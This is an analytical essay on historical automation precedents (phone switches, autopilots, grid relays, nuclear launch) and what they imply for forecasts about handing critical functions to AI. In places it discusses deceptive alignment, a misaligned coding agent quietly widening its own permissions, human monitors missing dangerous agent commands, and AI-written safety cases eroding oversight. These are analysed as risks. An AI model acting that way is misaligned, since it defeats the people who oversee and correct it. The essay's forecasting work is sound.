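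The cockpit is the clearest case of regulators and unions slowing automation. *Safety Starts With 2*, a campaign by the ITF, an international federation of transport unions, demands at least two pilots at every stage of every flight and calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation". Share trading fits this pattern worst, because the regulator did much to bring the machines in. Britain's nuclear regulator also expects automatic safety systems for fast-developing faults. Unions can speed up automation by accident. The 1945 strike by New York's lift operators cost the city $100 million in lost taxes, according to Gizmodo, and gave building owners a reason to do without operators. According to Realtime1960s, by 1963 the president of the operators' union expected the job to vanish from New York within a decade.

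AI Impacts suggests that regulators are often cautious because they take the blame if something they approved goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well. This may help explain the European decision on single pilots, but not the SEC's push for electronic trading. Investors could see the lower trading costs almost at once, which may have given the SEC more credit than regulators usually get. There is little evidence about liability in any of these cases. The clearest example concerns people rather than automation. Investigators of the 2003 blackout worried that fear of lawsuits would deter dispatchers from cutting power to customers.

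### Three generalisations

A common claim is that machines take over execution while people keep the authority to set goals. Telephones, lifts, metros, grids and chemical and nuclear plants support it, as do nuclear missiles, which steer themselves to targets that people chose. Trading supports it only partly, because some programs also select which shares to buy, although their owners still set the overall aim and risk limits. Aviation also has exceptions. An A320's computers can block a pilot's command, and pilots must follow a collision-avoidance instruction even if a controller disagrees. In both cases engineers and regulators set the rules in advance, so some of the pilot's authority passed to them as well as to the machine.

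The claim that people delegate execution but keep the goals is less reassuring than it sounds, because it could remain true while people decided less and less. The line between a goal and its execution moves. Pilots went from choosing each heading to entering a whole route, and programmers went from approving each line of code to approving a finished change. At every stage people kept the goals, but they made fewer and broader choices.

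Failures also generally lead to limits and seldom to reversal, as with the Flash Crash, the 2003 blackout, the 737 MAX crashes and the Patriot shootings. After Three Mile Island the regulator restricted the operators, and after the collision over Überlingen pilots had to put the machine's instructions ahead of a controller's. The main exceptions are Yokohama's trains, the Ukrainian grid, the Citation exemptions and the AI companies' restrictions on their own agents in 2026. Hackers forced the Ukrainian reversal, and in the Citation case the FAA took authority from lone pilots, not from a machine. The FAA's decision may not be final. AIN reports that the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, has conceded that the decision looked abrupt, while maintaining that it rested on years of data.

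In all of these exceptions an alternative was ready, such as the manual controls on Yokohama's trains or the second seat in the Citations, whereas telephone companies no longer had one. This pattern fits the delegation premise, but it would also appear if the machines simply worked well, because people tend to discard the alternative once they trust a machine.

Reversals are probably underreported. A trading firm that switches off a bad program, or a programmer who goes back to approving an agent's commands, leaves little public record, whereas a large accident usually leads to an official report.

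The evidence is more mixed on whether people kept in a system for safety lose effective control. The copilots of Air France 447, FirstEnergy's dispatchers and Knight Capital's staff all had authority that they couldn't use well, and testers approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. But Texan dispatchers saved their grid in 2021, American officers recognised the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, and Ukrainian crews restored power within hours.

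The people who succeeded usually had a source of information independent of the fault, and enough time or practice to use it. The American officers, for example, could check the sensors directly. But independent information doesn't guarantee success, since FirstEnergy's dispatchers dismissed a correct report from a neighbouring company.

These cases are better evidence that human control is often weak than that people lose it over time. To show a loss, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after automation, and few have. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but their attention declined within a single session, which doesn't show that people lose skill over a career. Accident reports also make the problem look worse than it is, because they leave out most of the errors that people catch.

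### Refusing a machine and never wanting one

A society may lack a machine because people refused something useful or because nobody wanted it. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of a machine that spreads caviar on roads. Its absence is no evidence of restraint. To find real restraint, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases that meet three conditions:

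1. Somebody could have expected to gain substantial value from the technology.
2. They didn't pursue it.
3. They held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them.

Whether a technology is worth using can depend on who would use it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of geoengineering, estimates its direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and its worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. But a coastal city could protect itself with flood defences for the same money or less, and an oil company would gain little. A large country might have a net gain of about $10 billion a year, so the main thing to explain is why large countries have held back.

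Nuclear launch meets the second condition, as far as outsiders know. Whether it meets the first depends on the country. Soviet leaders had a strong reason to want automatic retaliation because they feared a strike that would kill them all. The United States had less to gain from it because it could rely on its submarines, so it was more like the city that can build flood defences.

The third condition is the difficult one. An accidental nuclear war would probably have killed the leaders along with everyone else, and an automatic system would have taken away their most important power. Concern for other people may have played a part, but self-interest was reason enough. So although leaders refused a technology that at least one government had seriously considered, their refusal isn't good evidence that people will give up an advantage for the sake of others.

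Single-pilot airliners fit the third condition better and the first two worse. Somebody wanted them, since EASA lists potential efficiency gains and the industry's needs among its reasons for studying smaller crews. But Rutten and colleagues expected little financial benefit under the present limits on working hours. A regulator stopped the airlines, largely to protect passengers, and it would have received none of the savings.

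The decision is also closer to a postponement than a refusal. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going ahead.

The project's own cases have similar weaknesses. One case concerns trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which might have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner. The lives saved would have been worth a great deal to society, but it isn't clear that the vaccine makers would have earned much more. AI Impacts says this uncertainty about who could capture the value is the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. It has investigated only three cases in detail, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists others, including human genetic engineering and nuclear explosions in construction, as merely plausible.

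The opposite mistake is to assume that a missing technology could never have worked. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, a 2022 essay, argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons governments built and forget the ones they abandoned. For example, governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. But motives are hard to establish. The essay attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring, though the limited range of early batteries would explain much of it without any cultural preference.

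Refusals to automate can also be temporary. According to the Richmond Fed, the Bell companies, which AT&T later led, didn't reply when Almon Strowger offered them his automatic switch. Their managers thought operators were more flexible and gave better service, and that dialling pushed work onto the customer. For years the companies used automatic exchanges only as a stopgap in places too small to justify an operator.

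Bell objected that the machine did the job worse than a person, and this objection weakened as the machine improved. EASA's objection to single-pilot airliners is similar, so better equipment for monitoring pilots and checking their actions could overcome much of it. The objection to automatic nuclear launch should last longer, because it depends on how much harm a single mistake could do. A more accurate machine would weaken that objection only if its builders could prove its accuracy.

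## What the precedents imply for forecasts about AI

People on both sides of the debate about delegation to AI appeal to history. Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to delegate critical functions to AI slowly and within limits, as they think has happened with other technologies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, like Kulveit and colleagues, expect many sensible local decisions to add up to a dependence that nobody can undo. Past automation supports some premises of each argument much better than others.

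### The argument for slow, limited delegation

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute makes roughly the following argument:

1. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory invents it.
2. Organisations are slow to use AI in high-consequence tasks, because mistakes are costly and regulators step in.
3. In other tasks, diffusion still takes decades, because people and organisations have to change how they work.
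4. A system has to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusts it with more.
5. When something goes wrong, or firms compete by cutting corners on safety, regulation follows.

Some forecasters conclude that machines will take over the fast, narrow parts of a job while people keep control of the whole, as in a nuclear reactor.

"AI as Normal Technology" draws its main evidence that danger slows adoption from about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these still use simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. For example, the health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One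 of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

But danger doesn't always slow adoption. Engineers adopted grid relays and reactor shutdown systems almost at once, because they feared a late action more than a wrong one. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim therefore applies better to an AI system that prescribes drugs than to one that disconnects a hospital's computers during a cyberattack.

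"AI as Normal Technology" cites electricity as evidence that diffusion takes decades. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, economists could still find little effect on productivity, because factories first had to rearrange their floors around production lines. AT&T's slow conversion to dial telephones fits this pattern, but software development doesn't. In April 2025 the essay said AI's effect on real-world software engineering seemed modest, and by October 2026 AI wrote most of Google's production code. This suggests that habit and organisation alone may delay AI by only a few years, but it doesn't refute the essay's argument about high-consequence tasks, since nobody needs a licence to write most software.

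Trusting machines in stages, as they proved reliable, worked well for earlier automation because a relay that passed its tests had no motive to behave differently once it was protecting a city. An AI system might behave well only until it has more power, which is known as deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, replies that people are already giving AI access to consequential decisions even though researchers have observed some deception. One of its examples is the Pentagon's request to use Anthropic's most advanced model for "all lawful purposes". Although this was only a request, it suggests that some organisations won't wait for AI to build a long record in less critical work.

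Narayanan and Kapoor have good examples of regulation following failure. New curbs on trading followed the Flash Crash. Cruise, a self-driving car company, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. They also give a counterexample. Social media companies competed to make their feeds more compelling, and regulators were slow to act because it was hard to show the feeds had caused any particular harm. A gradual loss of control over AI might look more like social media than like a plane crash. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as a process involving many AI systems, with no single defining event. Regulators who normally act after disasters might then have nothing to respond to until very late.

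The essay excludes military AI, where Hendrycks and colleagues think withdrawal would be hardest. The historical evidence there is mixed, since armed forces automated air defence but left the decision to launch nuclear weapons to humans.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also closer to their opponents than the debate suggests, because they accept that people will often stop checking each action an AI system takes. They expect that if a person has to approve everything, either the approval will become a formality or a less safe product will win in the market. But they think organisations can still keep control by auditing systems, monitoring them for unusual behaviour, limiting their permissions and installing automatic cut-offs. Chemical plants and trading already work much like this, with mixed results when the limits had gaps.

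Kapoor and Narayanan say in a reply to critics, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that readers can accept their economic argument without their safety argument. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they also acknowledge that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Slow diffusion mainly gives people longer to notice problems and build safeguards. It isn't enough to keep people running critical functions, because a handover that takes forty years can still end with machines running them.

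### The argument for broad dependence

Combining the two papers on dependence gives an argument like this:

1. AI becomes able to do most mental work, including much of management.
2. Organisations that insist on human checks lose out to those that don't.
3. Each handover makes the next one more necessary.
4. People lose the skills and staff they would need to take the work back.
5. Institutions that no longer need people serve them less well.

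Hendrycks and colleagues argue that once AI sets the pace of business, a company needs more AI to keep up. Kulveit and colleagues add that dependence can begin before AI can do the work. If firms and students expect AI to do a job within a few years, they have less reason to pay for training, and the resulting shortage of trained people makes automation more attractive.

Only Kulveit and colleagues develop the point about institutions. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives even dictators some reason to keep them content. States that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI produced most of the wealth and did most of the government's work, many more states might be in that position. This could happen without any AI system being misaligned, since each could do exactly what its owner asked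 while the economy and the state moved away from what most people want.

Past automation supports the claim that competition will push firms to delegate to AI, but only in cases like share trading, where no common rule held firms back. In airline cockpits, such rules did. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that we can't rely on these rules, because companies that profit from AI will spend some of the money on changing them.

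In 1981 the pilots' union obtained a presidential review by threatening a nationwide stoppage, because airlines couldn't fly without its members. Workers whom AI had largely replaced could not make such a threat. Past resistance to automation may therefore be a poor guide to future resistance, even if people feel just as strongly.

Jedlička thinks these scenarios portray people as too passive. He expects movements for and against AI, countries that adopt it at different speeds, and individuals who resist because they feel pushed. He argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, similarly warns of a stronger political backlash if AI researchers simply accept that machines will do much of their work.

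Jedlička's argument is a good reason to doubt that dependence is inevitable, but it doesn't establish how often resistance succeeds. It uses history mainly to illustrate what could happen, not to estimate how often it does. In the cases examined here, resistance more often delayed automation or changed its terms than stopped it. American pilots kept a third person in some cockpits for over a decade after the regulator had approved crews of two, but they eventually lost that dispute.

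A forecast of delegation to AI is largely a forecast about institutions, so evidence from these cases about how institutions behave is relevant even if AI belongs in a different category from earlier technologies. That difference, which may be real, is the strongest objection to using the cases. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that electricity is the wrong comparison because earlier technologies helped people think, whereas AI can do the thinking. It adds, perhaps correctly, that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology, and that a slow change can still be unprecedented.

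A harder objection to answer is that AI may improve too quickly for societies to adapt as they did to earlier machines, by watching them fail and then changing the rules. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts that AI will begin improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years, producing systems that could overcome the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. If AI development went ten times faster, a regulator who took three years to respond to an accident would be writing rules for a machine that had since been surpassed by what was once thirty years' worth of progress.

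Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement, and Narayanan now says the framework holds "unless and until" such a break occurs. Such a break looks more likely now than when they wrote the essay, since agents already do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies.

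The two camps do agree on some policy. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, their joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, opposes letting AI control critical systems by itself. So both treat delegation as something people could still decide against.

### How AI differs from earlier machines

Each function automated in the past needed its own machine, its own engineers and usually decades of development. A telephone switch, for example, couldn't run a lift. The same AI model can write software, summarise a grid's alarms and advise a bank, so many functions could become candidates for automation at once rather than one at a time. This suggests a faster and broader handover than in the past. But a good record in one function doesn't automatically transfer to another, so a model's success at building web pages would give a nuclear regulator little reason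 to trust it.

AI also spreads as software, often without new equipment, so an AI company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* objects that people don't necessarily use a tool when it becomes available. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In 2024 about 12% of American doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

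Those figures are old for a fast-moving technology. But in November 2026, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) still described people as taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". Both descriptions can be accurate because programmers at AI companies and the general public are very different users. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant availability probably speeds diffusion slightly.

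Organisations can also withdraw software quickly, at least technically. Anthropic, for example, could cut its test agents off from the internet without dismantling anything. Finding people to do the work afterwards is harder, and software doesn't make that easier. Organisations may even hand over more work because they expect to be able to reverse the decision.

The biggest difference may be that AI can also do the supervisor's job. When earlier machines took over a task, people moved to directing the work. In Kulveit and colleagues' example, calculators took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate. AI can increasingly make that decision too. In Anthropic's coding tool, a second AI model has already replaced the person who approved each command. This difference points towards more complete handovers, and is the only one on this list that bears directly on goal-setting.

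Aviation and nuclear regulators, however, are likely to move more slowly with AI than they did with earlier automation, because they have to certify the systems and neural networks are harder to check than ordinary flight software. In fields without such a regulator, the same difficulty may not slow adoption at all, but organisations will know less about what they have adopted.

AI could also reduce the delay by helping to write its own safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI can devise tests, search for faults and produce mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. A small, separate program can check such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. But people still have to judge whether the specification covers everything that matters. Spain's automatic load shedding met its specification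 in 2025 but didn't prevent that year's blackout.

Tests and arguments written by AI are harder to check than proofs, especially if the reviewers also rely on AI. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that people lose practical control of an AI system as they understand less of what it is doing, even if the model remains aligned. AI-written safety cases would probably speed up adoption, but they could weaken the checking that makes slow adoption reassuring.

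Finally, AI could fail in many sectors at once. The relay that disconnected the Sammis–Star line in Ohio posed no direct threat to aircraft in Asia, whose computers had different designs and makers. If hospitals, banks and power companies all used the same model, they would share its faults. Suppose that ten sectors each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more sectors fail in the same year is about one in 9,000. If the failures all come from one shared fault, the chance is one in 100, although each sector's own risk is still 1%.

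Shared faults make a handover more dangerous, but it isn't clear whether they make a handover more likely. A failure across several sectors would give governments a much stronger reason to intervene than an accident at a single company. It would also make it harder to take back control, because all the affected sectors would need trained people at the same time.

Overall, the differences suggest faster handovers to AI in lightly regulated work. In aviation or nuclear power, the net effect is less clear, because AI is harder to certify but could also help with certification.

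### A worked estimate

A forecaster might try to estimate a probability from the historical cases by counting a function as handed over if machines did most of its execution within 50 years of the first working system. Seven cases remain after excluding coding agents, because AI is the subject of the forecast, and unattended metros, whose 50 years don't end until 2031.

Five of the seven precedents qualify. Grid protection and reactor shutdown do so easily. Share trading took about 30 years, even counting from the first automatic matching, and autopilots probably took around 40. If dial's share of AT&T's network grew steadily during the 1930s, telephones passed the halfway point about 47 years after Strowger's invention. The two that don't qualify are lifts, which took about 70 years, and the nuclear launch decision, which has never passed to machines as far as outsiders know.

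To estimate an underlying rate from so few cases, we need a starting assumption, called a prior. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before we look at the evidence. After s successes in n cases, the average estimate is then

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

which here gives 6/9, or 0.67. The full result is a spread of possible rates, known as a beta distribution, and 90% of it lies between roughly 0.40 and 0.89. Even if we accept every judgement so far, then, the record is compatible with societies handing over fewer than half of such functions or nearly all of them.

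Small changes in those judgements move the answer a good deal.

| How we count | Successes | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-year limit | 5 of 7 | 0.67 | 0.40–0.89 |
| Same, but dating lifts from their arrival in large offices in 1950 | 6 of 7 | 0.78 | 0.53–0.95 |
| Telephones and autopilots recoded as failures | 3 of 7 | 0.44 | 0.19–0.71 |
| Relays and reactor shutdown merged into one case | 4 of 6 | 0.63 | 0.34–0.87 |
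| Both of these changes together | 2 of 6 | 0.38 | 0.13–0.66 |
| 10-year limit, with metros added | 2 of 8 | 0.30 | 0.10–0.55 |

Shortening the limit from 50 years to 35 would be enough to recode telephones and autopilots without any new facts, and there is no particular reason to prefer either limit. The shorter limit would also add unattended metros as a failure, which would lower the mean slightly further, to 0.40.

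It is reasonable to count relays and reactor shutdown as one case because both act in emergencies when a person would be too slow. Counting them separately would treat one reason for automating as two pieces of evidence. The other cases aren't fully independent either, because cheap computers helped to automate trading, route-following and grid control within a few decades of one another, and most of the evidence comes from the United States.

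The 10-year limit matters most for forecasts about AI in the 2030s. Only relays and reactor shutdown meet it, so the estimate is weak evidence about functions that people can perform fast enough. Coding agents would have met it easily, but including them would mean assuming that AI's easiest case so far is typical.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem than the choice of dates. Writers tend to remember automation that was complete, like lifts, or that failed spectacularly, like the Flash Crash. Lift operators are an extreme case, and a random sample of occupations would almost certainly have missed them. The cases also leave out projects that engineers abandoned before anyone outside had heard of them. Adding two such failures would turn five out of seven into five out of nine and lower the mean to 0.55. The interval can't account for this bias, because the calculation assumes that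 the cases are a fair sample of the functions that AI might take over.

The estimate also covers only one function, while the delegation premise requires societies to hand over enough of them. Suppose a catastrophe required AI to be running five particular functions, each with a two-thirds chance of handover. If societies decided about each one independently, the chance of handing over all five would be (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. If one decision settled them all, the chance would be 67%. Earlier machines came closer to the independent case because each function needed its own equipment. A general-purpose AI system would probably fall between the two cases.

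Above all, the calculation counts only the delegation of execution. If we instead count cases in which machines gained the authority to choose the overall goals and to decide whether they could be switched off, there are none among the seven. The same formula then gives a mean of 0.11, with a 90% interval from about 0.01 to 0.31. This low figure mostly reflects what the machines were capable of, so it is weak evidence that people won't give goal-setting authority to AI. A telephone switch couldn't have set goals for a telephone company, so AT&T never had the chance to refuse. Even the machines that might have decided on a nuclear launch would have applied conditions that people had chosen.

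### Whether delegated execution could be enough

The importance of this gap depends on what a catastrophe would require. The historical record supports a substantial part of the delegation premise if execution alone is enough, but much less of it if AI must also gain the authority to set goals.

Automating execution has been enough to cause disasters, such as the 737 MAX crashes and Knight Capital's losses. In both cases, though, the software's limited reach kept the harm from spreading further. The MAX's software couldn't affect other kinds of aircraft, and Knight could disconnect its servers.

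Execution could cause a much larger catastrophe only if those limits were missing or failed. That could happen if a single action were irreversible, as with a nuclear launch, or if the same fault struck many critical functions at once. An AI system might also change its own limits, which earlier machines couldn't do; a relay, for example, had no means of rewriting its own settings. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists ways that over-reliance on AI could erode security, including access rules that silently widen and safety constraints in robot software that subtly weaken. A coding agent that maintains such rules has only been asked to carry out a task, but a misaligned one could use that task to gain permissions that nobody meant to give it.

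People could also misuse delegated execution. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation someone needs to seize power. A general planning a coup has to persuade soldiers, who can refuse. A machine that faithfully executed the general's orders would remove that obstacle. This scenario falls outside the delegation premise as defined here, because the machine sets no goals and isn't misaligned with its user, but it follows from the same kind of handover.

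In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people would keep formal authority over goals but lose effective authority. Voters might still choose politicians, and politicians might still pass laws, but AI systems would draft the bills, explain the options and interpret the results. Something similar could happen in companies. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan apparently imagined chief executives deferring to AI on most or all of their big decisions. If that is a fair summary, even a future that he regards as normal might leave people with little real control over goals.

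History provides only a few hints about this kind of change. In many of the cases, people came to make fewer and broader choices, and the KGB's VRYAN program influenced what Soviet leaders believed without taking any decision away from them. Adoption lags and counts of automated tasks would not capture such changes, because a company whose chief executive approves every AI recommendation would look much the same by these measures as one whose chief executive thinks each of them through.

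Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring delegation more directly, such as by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Researchers could also measure how often people overrule AI. Users of Anthropic's coding tool still reject many of its plans. If they began to approve nearly all of them, the change would be hard to interpret, because the plans might have improved or the users might have stopped reading them. Researchers could test whether users were still reading the plans by inserting some bad ones, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and counting how many people noticed.
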